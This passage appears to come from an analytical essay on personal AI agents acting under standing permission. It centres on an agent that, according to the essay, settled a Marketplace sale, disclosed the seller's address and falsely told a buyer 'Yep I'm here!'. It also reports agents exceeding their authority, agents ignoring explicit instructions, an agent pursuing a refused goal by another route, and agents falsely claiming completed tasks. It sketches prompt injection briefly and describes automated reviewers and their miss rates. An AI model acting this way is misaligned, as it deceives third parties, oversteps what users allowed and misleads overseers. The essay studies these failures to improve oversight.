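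A rule by type of action is predictable, which Shneiderman would have liked, but it can put very different messages in one class, such as a Marketplace reply that says "Yes, still available" and one that gives a home address. Meta had automated Marketplace replies before Muse existed, with a March feature described in *Facebook adds Meta AI auto-replies to Marketplace messages* (Gülen, 2026). In the late-night summary that Constantin quotes, Muse called the false "Yep I'm here!" message "my auto-reply". If that description is right and a fixed rule produced the message, the system may not have estimated whether Robb would want it sent.

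The last control is a second AI agent, Sentinel, which reviews the actions Muse suggests and allows them, blocks them or sends them to the user. Sentinel runs on the same cloud computer as Muse, but Meta keeps the two apart at the system level, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval.

A separate reviewer is a sensible precaution because it might not be misled by the same things as the first agent. But it can only enforce limits that somebody has set. If "always allow" covered a reply containing the address, Sentinel had little basis for blocking it. To block "Yep I'm here!", Sentinel would have needed information that Robb was out.

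Anthropic has also moved away from asking every time. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission at each turn, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic has since built an "auto mode" that automates the safer approvals. The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that the questions were unnecessary, because with the utilities in the table, an agent that is 93% sure should still ask. The requests probably included many that nearly everyone would approve and a few that deserved real thought, and the gain comes from telling these apart.

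An assistant can decide whether to remind, ask or act by considering whether anyone can undo the action. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of university lecture slides, recommends letting an agent work freely on reversible tasks in a closed-off environment, and scrutinising irreversible actions that send something outside it. Software can restore a deleted file from a copy, but "disclosure has no undo". By this test, Muse's reply with the address needed more scrutiny than many purchases, since shops take returns.

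By the same test, read-only access seems less harmless. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Sataua (2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, who points out that an agent with access to a credit card can read its whole transaction history within seconds. The owner can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

Within the limits these controls set, the language model can still stop and ask a question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested how well models do this in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They removed details from descriptions of programming problems and gave the models a simulated user who knew the missing details. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, so they often didn't ask when they should have. When they did talk to the user,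 they got useful information and solved considerably more of the problems.

*QuestBench*, by Li, Kim and Wang, gave models problems that each lacked one fact and tested whether they could pick the question that would supply it. The best models did well on school arithmetic but chose correctly only about 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. Some failed to pick the right question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

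Newer models have overtaken the ones in both tests, so the scores are probably out of date. The tests also covered only part of what a personal agent must do. They hid a fact that the model needed to finish its task. Muse had everything it needed to arrange the pickup, but it should have noticed that Robb might want a say in it. A model could be excellent at finding missing facts and still be poor at noticing when someone might want to be consulted.

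### Where the calculation breaks

Everything above depends on *p*, and an agent's estimates of it can be wrong. The estimates are well calibrated if, among all the messages the agent rates at 98%, the user wants about 98%. Suppose the user wants only 90% of them. The agent sends them all, since 98% is above the threshold, and gains nothing on average, whereas asking would have gained 0.71 each time.

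Such errors are hard to notice near the top of the scale. In a hundred messages, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes one mistake on average, and one that is right 98% of the time makes two. Robb would need many keyboard sales to tell which of the two agents he had.

LookOut only had to estimate whether the user wanted to schedule something. A reply that settles a sale has several parts, and the user may want only some of them. Suppose Muse estimates a 97% probability for each of four things Robb might want: to answer this buyer, to accept the price, to meet tonight and to give out the address. If these are independent, the probability that he wants all four is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. That is too low for Muse to send the reply, even if it has no way to ask him.

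Someone other than the user may also have written the evidence. LookOut inferred what its user wanted from emails other people had sent him, and the worst result was usually an unneeded calendar window. People have more reason to manipulate an agent that can send messages and spend money. The lecture slides describe prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source competes with the instructions the agent should follow. A buyer who writes "as the owner already agreed" could raise *p* even if Robb never agreed to anything.

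Even a perfect *p* doesn't account for consequences missing from the table. A designer who lists what can go wrong with a Marketplace reply may think of a lost sale or an irritated buyer but overlook a stranger waiting outside the seller's home. The value of zero for doing nothing can also be wrong. It was reasonable before Muse arranged the pickup, when silence would only have made the buyer wait longer for an answer. By 9:15 he was standing at the building, and every minute of silence left him worse off. Muse's earlier messages had changed the value of its later choices, so a table drawn up that morning would have been wrong by evening.

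Small actions can also combine to have an effect that no calculation about a single action includes. If each message affects only its own outcome, the expected utilities add, so a hundred messages that are each worth sending are also worth sending as a group. But the keyboard messages affected one another's outcomes. Saying that the keyboard was available committed Robb to very little, and so did naming a time when buyers could collect it. Once the buyer also had an agreed price and the address, he had an invitation to come. The lecture slides describe an attack with the same structure, in which one email gets an agent to take a series of routine steps that together give a stranger control of the user's computer.

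Recipients face a version of this problem too. One needless enquiry takes up half a minute of a landlord's time, so each tenant's agent can reasonably treat that as almost nothing. If five hundred agents each send one, the landlord spends a morning dealing with them.

Checking every step more strictly would help somewhat, but the agent would also ask many more questions. It could instead apply the calculation to the whole plan before taking the first step it can't undo. Muse's activity record already covers planned as well as completed actions, so it may contain the information needed for this. One question would have been enough for the keyboard sale: "A buyer wants to collect tonight between eight and ten, at this price. Shall I accept and send him your address?"

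## What a person permits when switching an agent on

Muse asked Robb one question when he connected it to Marketplace, and he answered "always allow". Whether he permitted what followed depends on what that answer covered. His answer concerned messages that nobody had written yet, but philosophers have drawn most of their ideas about consent from surgery, medical research and sex, where a person usually agrees to a particular act.

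### Information, voluntariness, scope and revocability

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person consenting. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), describe it as an authorisation given intentionally, with substantial understanding and free from control by others. Valid consent therefore needs information and voluntariness. It also permits only a certain range of acts, called its scope, and the person who gave it can normally revoke it. When permission is standing, it is somewhat harder to keep consent informed, voluntary, clear in scope and revocable.

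If Muse had asked Robb to approve each message, he would have seen the buyer's name, the price and the address before anything went out. A request for standing permission can only describe a class of messages. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research, have the same difficulty, because donors agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. Defenders of this "broad consent" think donors can understand the arrangement if they know what kinds of research it allows and that an ethics committee will review each study. Critics doubt that such consent is informed.

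Robb knew less than a typical donor. No committee read his messages, and some of what he didn't know had already been settled. The reply template that EconoTimes describes contained the address, and Meta could have displayed it next to the "always allow" button.

Nobody made Robb try Muse, but the voluntariness condition can also depend on how tiresome the company that designs an agent makes it to refuse standing permission. If the alternative is a prompt for every "Yes, still available", many people will tap "always" to make the prompts stop. Refusing is also harder for some people than for others. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, observes that this kind of help can be transformative for people stretched by caregiving or a disability. They can still consent freely, but a product that offers them only broad permission or none takes advantage of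 how much they need it.

Robb and Meta differed over the scope of his consent. Onora O'Neill argues in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that people consent to an act under a particular description, and that their consent does not automatically extend to other descriptions of the same act. Robb consented to "replies to buyers". One of those replies was also "telling a stranger where I live", and he could consent to replies without consenting to that. Similarly, a patient can agree to a blood test without agreeing to everything a laboratory could learn from her blood.

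In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Tom Dougherty argues that the scope of a person's consent depends on evidence about how to interpret what he did, and not simply on his private intention. If it depended on intention alone, nobody could ever rely on a yes, because the person who gave it could always describe the act in a way he hadn't had in mind. A guest who hears "help yourself to anything in the fridge" may eat the last slice of cake, even if the host was privately saving it.

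The evidence in Robb's case is mixed. He had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location, which suggests that he wanted some buyer to have it eventually. But the prompt was about messages, and he had asked Muse to handle enquiries. Meta also wrote the prompt, so it produced much of the evidence it would now rely on. That seems to weaken its claim to have understood Robb's answer, just as a host would have a weaker claim to have understood a guest's answer if the host had also written the question.

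Robb told Muse never to agree to another pickup without checking. This revoked its permission to do so in later sales, but the buyer still had his address and a reason to be annoyed. Switching off an agent's access and removing what it has learned are also separate operations. Sataua reports that OpenAI's users can stop their dots from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but that this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received. Meta says Muse's users can tell it to "forget" particular things.

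Even disconnecting an agent may not work immediately. Vogel cites a *TechCrunch* report on Instinct, another personal assistant, in which one tester couldn't get his data deleted and another received a summary of her inbox hours after she disconnected her account. A person can also forget that they gave permission. Unless it expires, permission Robb gave for a keyboard in September would still cover a sofa the following March.

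### Holding an address and giving it out

CSDN's account of the sale, carried in Wallstreetcn's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, treats Muse's steps, from accepting a price to claiming to be at home, as separate acts. CSDN asks whether authorising an agent to complete a task also authorises it to decide every step.

The first distinction is between permission to hold information and permission to disclose it. Your dentist may keep your home address but would wrong you by giving it to another patient. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Helen Nissenbaum argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. Disclosing an address can violate them even if the address isn't secret, since nearly everyone gives theirs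 to somebody.

Muse sent Robb's address to a buyer. That is normal on Marketplace, where a buyer collecting a keyboard has to know where to go. The terms of sharing it matter most, and ordinarily a seller gives out his address once he has agreed to sell to that buyer and to be there at a certain time. Robb says he had not agreed to either.

So whether Muse was right to give out the address depends on the second distinction, between permission to reply and permission to agree terms. A shop assistant may be allowed to tell you that a coat is in stock but not to take thirty dollars off the price. If Robb permitted Muse only to answer enquiries, he had not agreed to any deal, and the usual reason for giving a buyer the address was missing. If he also permitted Muse to settle sales, giving the address to the man who had just bought the keyboard would be hard to fault. A setting that hid the address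 until Robb confirmed the deal would have dealt with both problems.

Neither distinction covers the reply "Yep I'm here!" Permission to reply lets the agent decide what to say about a keyboard, but it can't ordinarily be read as permission to make up where the seller is.

Meta already draws the second distinction when Muse is buying. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes connecting a shop, letting the agent read an inbox and authorising a purchase as three different permissions. Each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card. An agent buying a 15-dollar keyboard for someone would therefore have stopped for approval at the checkout, whereas Muse sold one without stopping. The difference is probably because a purchase takes money out of the user's account. A seller can also lose money by accepting too little, but no card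 payment marks that loss.

Other assistants have also made commitments when asked only to enquire. Vogel retells a *Forbes* story about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. She argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send emails from it.

### Twenty students and an email to a professor

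*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people care about these distinctions when an agent does its job well. The researchers gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to carry out with OpenClaw, the open-source agent, which was set up with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky.

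| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with the email, and that was the task where they most wanted to be asked first, by far. The researchers had rated the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, since a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong file for a grade, yet students were about as relaxed about it as about the schedule. The agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting, whereas the agent sent the email to another person itself.

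All 20 students wrote that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Many of them thought the email itself was fine. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. One student, P3, thought it risky to let OpenClaw send an email unchecked but added that it "did a good job with the information provided".

The agent may have been authorised, because the task was to write *and send* an email. A student identified as P18 admitted having told OpenClaw to send it, but still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." O'Neill's point about descriptions explains how these two views can be consistent. P18 had consented to sending an email that fit the task's description, without having seen the email that OpenClaw would write. A boss who says "send them a letter declining" may likewise expect to see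 the letter first.

Surprises on the user's own computer also bothered some students. Eight remarked that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it. Nobody else would see that file, and deleting it takes a second, so most of them might have been satisfied if the agent had mentioned it.

The sample was small, and every participant was a computer science undergraduate at one university. They all did the tasks in the same order, and the email was the first task in which the agent acted outside the folder, which may explain some of their reaction to it. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lack of trust may be because the email was only adequate. Pochampally and colleagues didn't ask the students to rate their regret. They inferred it from written comments and from the wish to be asked, which a person can have without regretting anything. They also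 used a version of OpenClaw that sends without a preview, so the result partly reflects that design.

They argue that real accounts would provoke stronger reactions, since the students objected even though they knew the email was going to a test address. That seems likely for a first use, but less clear for the two-hundredth email, when someone has seen the agent get it right for months. Despite their objections, the students tended to agree that they would use such an agent in future with the right safeguards, giving that statement an average of 4.45 out of 5.

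### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of complaints. The researchers gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They excluded general grumbling and cases where the agent simply couldn't do the work. An AI model sorted the posts, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers divided these failures into 23 categories in seven groups.

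Failures concerning the limits of the agent's authority made up 15.7% of the instances. About half of these involved work outside the task, such as rewriting three other functions when asked to fix one. Agents took consequential actions without asking in 4.2% of all instances and asked unnecessarily in 1.2%. The larger categories were wasting time and money (29.0%), departing from instructions or plans (26.8%) and giving the user a false account of what the agent had done or could do (17.3%).

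Mittal and colleagues warn against reading the counts as frequencies. Reddit posts about agents overstepping outnumber those about agents asking unnecessary questions by more than three to one, but people post about what annoys or alarms them, and an unnecessary question rarely seems worth a post. A follow-up survey supports the warning. The researchers showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, five categories each, and asked which they had encountered. The ranking by users' experience had practically no correlation with the ranking on Reddit.

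These users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures they rated as more serious tended to be ones they thought harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the 23 categories. They rated acting without asking as both serious and hard to notice, and needless asking as among the least serious failures. If they are right, a person who gives an agent standing permission is least likely to find out about the uses of it that matter most.

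The evidence for this is weaker than the number suggests. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, and people who had been through a failure found it less serious and easier to notice than people who were imagining it, so part of the pattern may be fear of the unfamiliar. A public record of agent incidents kept by the security firm Manifold offers some independent support. Vogel reports that the median incident among its 59 took 70 days to come to light, and that security controls detected only 11. Robb was lucky in a way, and heard the same evening because a buyer was standing outside the building.

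The Reddit posts are mostly about coding, where a user can compare versions of a file and restore the old one. They also take the user's side throughout. The taxonomy's group for false statements covers what an agent tells its own user. The message "Yep I'm here!" deceived someone else, so it has no obvious category.

After a failure, users most often changed their instructions to the agent. People who had only imagined the failure were more inclined to change its permissions, while those who had experienced one relied more on new instructions and on checking the work themselves. Robb likewise told Muse never to agree to another pickup without him. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure in the collection, at 13.0% of instances. Models may be getting better at this, since reports of the wider group of failures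 that includes this one fell from about 31% to 21% of the total over the eighteen months, but a limit enforced by other software doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

### Limits that other software can enforce

The most common such limit is the access token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Most large online services issue them under a standard called OAuth 2.0, which dates from 2012. When someone connects an agent to an account, the service lists the permissions the agent is requesting, which are called scopes. If the user agrees, the service gives the agent a token tied to those scopes, usually with an expiry time. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the service refuses any request that falls outside the scopes or comes after the token expires. Google, for example, has separate scopes for reading someone's mail and for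 sending it, so an agent can have one without the other.

Suppose Robb had connected an agent to Marketplace with a token that let it send messages for one day. The token wouldn't have limited the price the agent could agree to, because the agent could accept an offer in an ordinary message, and the service checks only whether the agent may send messages, not what those messages commit anyone to. The time limit wouldn't have helped either, since everything happened in less than a day.

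The address is more promising. If reading the pickup address had needed its own scope and Robb had withheld it, the agent could not have passed the address on, unless it was also in a template the agent could send or an old message it could read. Robb would also have had to answer the buyer's last question himself, which may be what he wanted.

Tokens have another weakness when a personal agent uses a website through a browser, logged in as its user. The agent can do whatever the user can do there, and the service may not be able to tell them apart. Banks have begun to object. Vogel describes financial institutions finding agents working in customers' accounts, and one agent that telephoned a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. As she says, people have not settled what authorisation means when software acts. A customer may willingly give an agent access that the bank never agreed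 to let anyone else use.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of three credentials, built on OAuth and a related standard for logging in. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and describes what kind of system it is. The third, the delegation token, links the two and records what the user allows the agent to do and for how long. A service that receives all three can check that the agent is acting for a real person and can record which of them did what.

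They would also let people state limits in ordinary language and have software translate these into rules that a machine can check and a person can inspect. Robb might write, "Don't go below twelve dollars, and check with me before anyone comes over." The software might then set a $12 minimum on accepted offers and require his approval before the agent releases the pickup address. For the first rule to work, Marketplace would need a distinct "accept offer" action with a separate price field, because the software can't check a minimum price against a message like "ok, that works for me".

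The buyer could also benefit if Marketplace let him see the credential. He would know the agent he was writing to could answer questions but not close a sale. In legal terms, this would make it hard for him to claim that the agent had apparent authority beyond its actual authority. He might also have asked to hear from Robb himself before driving across town.

Google published a more specialised tool for payments, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It uses digitally signed statements called mandates. The user's device signs a mandate with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that it has not been altered since. If the user is present, the shop prepares a cart with the items and the final price, and the user signs that exact cart. If the user will be away, he signs an intent mandate beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price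 and a deadline, and the agent may complete a purchase only within those conditions. A separate mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

A signed cart proves that the user approved a specific action, while an intent mandate gives the agent standing permission to act within set limits. Both are better evidence than a person's memory of tapping "always allow". Had Robb signed either one, he and Meta could have settled their argument by reading it. KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement with a similar purpose, in which Muse has its own profile at Walmart and the user sets a spending limit.

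The protocol serves buyers, so it would need some adapting for Robb, who was selling. He could have signed a mandate to accept twelve dollars or more, and a payment system that checked it would have rejected the lowball sale. But the check would happen only at payment, after the buyer had driven to the building, and this buyer never got as far as paying. A mandate of this kind covers only what someone pays, so it would not stop an agent from giving a stranger the address.

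In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, starts from an agent that published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, after Shambaugh rejected its code. The person responsible for the agent later got in touch anonymously. Schiavi wants every agent to have an "authority envelope" that sets out what it may do, to whom, with what data and under what constraints. He considers "the agent can use email" far too vague. An adequate envelope would specify what kinds of message the agent may send, to whom and for what purposes, and when it must stop or check with its owner.

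A publicly named person would authorise each envelope and remain answerable for the agent. They could pause or disable the agent at any time, and others could trace its actions to that person.

Robb's envelope might have allowed the agent to answer anyone who asked about the keyboard's condition or availability. The agent could have discussed prices down to twelve dollars without accepting one, and it would have had to stop as soon as a buyer proposed a time. These limits would have caught the problems with the price and the address before any harm was done. An envelope works better than the other tools because it covers the purpose of a message as well as the type of action, but it is a document, and something still has to enforce it. A payment system can check a number reliably, but software that checks whether a message "proposes a time" has to understand the message, and it will sometimes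 misunderstand.

Schiavi would keep the named owner answerable even when the agent acts outside the envelope. This would clearly have helped Shambaugh, who would have known whom to ask. But it is harsher on Robb, who would answer publicly for an envelope that Meta had largely written, including a template he hadn't seen.

All of these tools also take effort to set up. Robb was selling a 15-dollar keyboard, and ten minutes spent on rules would have used up much of the time he hoped to save. Pochampally and colleagues recommend settings for each type of action, such as always asking before an email and never before a file search, but they expect that people who face too many choices will pick something very permissive or very strict. A company could spare most sellers this work by setting a good default, such as "Answer questions, but check with me before you agree to anything", which is probably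 close to what most of them want.

### Instructions whose meaning depends on context

Suppose Robb had written a rule against giving out his address without approval. A buyer asks whether the building is the tall one beside the library, and the agent answers, "That's the one." The reply contains no address, so a filter that searches for one lets it through, and the buyer now knows where to go. "Sure, that works" is no easier to filter, because it accepts a price if the previous message named one and a color if the previous message was about colors.

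A capable language model can follow a conversation well enough to catch both examples. It has more trouble when the meaning of an instruction depends on facts outside the conversation. "Sell it today if you can" might mean that Robb would take five dollars because he is moving house, or that he wants money for dinner but would rather keep the keyboard than give it away. "Any time this evening" stops being true if a friend calls and he goes out, and no token or mandate can contain a fact that Robb didn't know when he set it up.

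People also don't carry a complete list of exceptions in their heads. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who says, "Show the children a game." The listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and ruled them out when he gave the order. He plainly need not have. Robb could likewise truthfully say that he never meant Muse to invite a stranger over while he was out. The possibility hadn't occurred to him when he tapped the button, and a person can't write a rule against something he hasn't thought of.

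## Whether human approval keeps a person in control

Robb couldn't write a rule against something he hadn't thought of, but he would probably have recognised the problem if he had seen it. If Muse had shown him a message inviting a stranger over that evening, he would have remembered that he was going out. Asking for approval just before acting therefore seems a natural remedy for permission given too early, but it works only if the person who taps "approve" is actually making a decision.

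### What a tap has to involve

Suppose the message to the buyer appears on Robb's phone at six o'clock with an "approve" button. To stay in control, he needs time to read it, which depends on what else he is doing and how many other prompts are waiting. He also needs to understand what the message will do, which may not be clear from the wording alone. Refusing must also be a realistic option. If refusing means answering all his buyers himself, he will approve messages he would rather have changed.

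Finally, the person must be able to stop the act by refusing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent does something irreversible and then asks about it. According to Robb, Muse first asked him about the sale when the buyer was already at the building.

Prompts often fail because users don't understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompting, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A Marketplace equivalent would be the prompt "Send your usual reply?", which doesn't show the address in the template.

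Refusals can fail as well, because the agent may pursue the same goal in another way. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

### Approving, planning, watching and reviewing

A person can check an agent's work at different moments, and each moment hides something.

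| Form of oversight | What the person sees | What tends to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One message or command, just before it takes effect | Harm that builds up over several innocent steps, and effects the prompt leaves out |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before any of them happens | Errors in carrying out a step, and changes after the approval |
| Watching with a stop button | The agent's activity as it happens | Quick actions, and anything that happens while attention drifts |
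| Reviewing afterwards | The result and the agent's record | Irreversible acts, and failures that look like successes |

Someone approving Muse's messages one by one might not have noticed that together they amounted to an invitation. A plan that listed the price, pickup and address together would have made the invitation obvious. But no plan would have included "Yep I'm here!", because nobody knew at six o'clock that the buyer would be outside at 9:27.

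People seem to read plans with some care, but they may then rely on them too much. *Waypoint* (2026) describes HULA, a programming tool, and reports that engineers approved 82% of its plans. It also reports that participants sometimes treated a plan as a substitute for the work, assuming the agent would follow it, so that they could spend less effort reviewing the code. A plausible plan can make this worse by leading people to trust the agent more than they should.

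Watching an agent takes sustained attention, and a stop button is little use to people who don't notice when theirs lapses. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe having paid less attention to an agent but often didn't notice it as it happened.

A reviewer starts with the agent's own account, which may be wrong. *CURA* (2026) tested an agent that completed four out of five desktop tasks. The agent claimed to have finished in 64 of its 71 failed runs and declared failure in none. A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one built by Microsoft researchers. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. The display could do more harm than good if the extra confidence leads them to check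 less next time.

### Approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and stop looking for signs that it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when people have seen so many harmless prompts that they approve the next one without reading it. This can happen even to someone who distrusts the agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit both by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

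The most detailed figures concern Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% the company reported earlier in the year. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything. A plan offers more to disagree with than a permission prompt does, and some of those rejections are probably requests for a different approach.

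A high approval rate could mean that most requests are fine, so Anthropic ran an experiment. It told 1,053 paid testers that they were in a coding study, but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

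The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a month's work on their computer. Anthropic was also about to make the automated reviewer its default, so it had an interest in the result. But real users don't seem especially vigilant either. By Anthropic's count, 62% have at some point turned off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

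The automated reviewer also makes mistakes. In a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Robb and Meta had a similar disagreement about "always allow".

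These results also upset the earlier calculation that favored asking, which assumed that the user would refuse every unwanted message. Suppose instead that he refuses only a share *q* of them, and keep the other numbers the same. Asking about an unwanted message still costs 0.1 for the interruption, and with probability 1 − *q* it also costs the full 9, because the message goes out anyway. The expected utility of asking becomes

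0.8*p* − (0.1 + 9(1 − *q*))(1 − *p*),

where *p* is again the probability that the user wants the message.

If *q* is 0.136, as in Anthropic's experiment, asking beats doing nothing only when *p* is above about 91%. Sending without asking beats doing nothing from 90% and beats asking from about 85%, so asking is not the best choice at any value of *p*. With these utilities, asking becomes worthwhile only if the user catches more than about 21% of unwanted messages. A company could respond by dropping the question or by writing a better one to raise *q*.

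Experienced users of Claude Code more often let it act without approving each step, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

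Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the work and stepping in. That is plausible, since users most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a message to a buyer often can't be tested until the buyer reacts.

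### Tracking and tracing

If someone can approve everything and still control very little, control must consist of more than approval. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define control over weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and governments had called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons without explaining in detail what it meant.

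Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person controls an action, in the sense that matters for responsibility, if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps them indoors may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen that method, and so is responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to decisions people make through machines, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

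The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends partly on what it would have done if things had been different. For example, one program was trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It got the answers right, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals.

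Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. The condition isn't met if one person has the first kind of understanding and another has the second. For example, programmers might know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Understanding may have been divided in a similar way with the keyboard, since Meta's designers were in a position to know what a reply template could disclose, and Robb knew that the account was his.

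Neither condition requires anybody to be present when the system acts. Suppose Dana and Lee each use an AI agent to sell keyboards. Dana approves forty messages in a row on a train. Lee spends ten minutes setting limits, tests them with a friend posing as a buyer, and then lets the agent send messages without approving any of them.

By the thirtieth message, Dana approves each one as soon as the box appears. All forty messages may be good, but if the thirty-first had accepted eight dollars or said that she was at home, she would have approved it despite having a strong reason to refuse. Her approvals therefore don't make the messages track her reasons. She meets half of the tracing condition, because she knows that people will hold her to what goes out in her name, but she has little idea what the messages say.

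Lee's agent can't accept less than twelve dollars, has no access to his address, and must stop when a buyer proposes a time. If someone offers eleven dollars while he is asleep, the agent turns it down. If he had set the minimum at ten, it could have accepted. Its behavior therefore depends on his reasons even when he is away. He has also seen how it behaves and accepts that he will have to answer for it. On this account, Lee has more control than Dana, even though she approves every message and he approves none.

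Lee's advantage disappears if the agent can ignore his limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a finding that permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. If a buyer mentions that the keyboard is for a colleague Lee is avoiding, none of Lee's limits will stop the sale, but Dana would notice the problem if she were still reading. Someone who reads four messages properly may do better than either of them.

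Few people can do exactly what Lee did. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. Such a reviewer might still meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for control, because they allow a system to track the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers instead of its user's. They leave open whose reasons are relevant, which they regard as a moral question. Meeting their conditions also doesn't guarantee good behavior, since Lee could set his agent to lie to buyers and still have excellent control over it.

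### Blame without control

Dana's approvals leave a record, so if message thirty-one causes trouble, anyone can look up when she agreed to it. That makes the evidence against her look worse than the evidence against Lee, even though she had less control.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in Dana's position come to take the blame. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

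One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor because they believed the system held too much water. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

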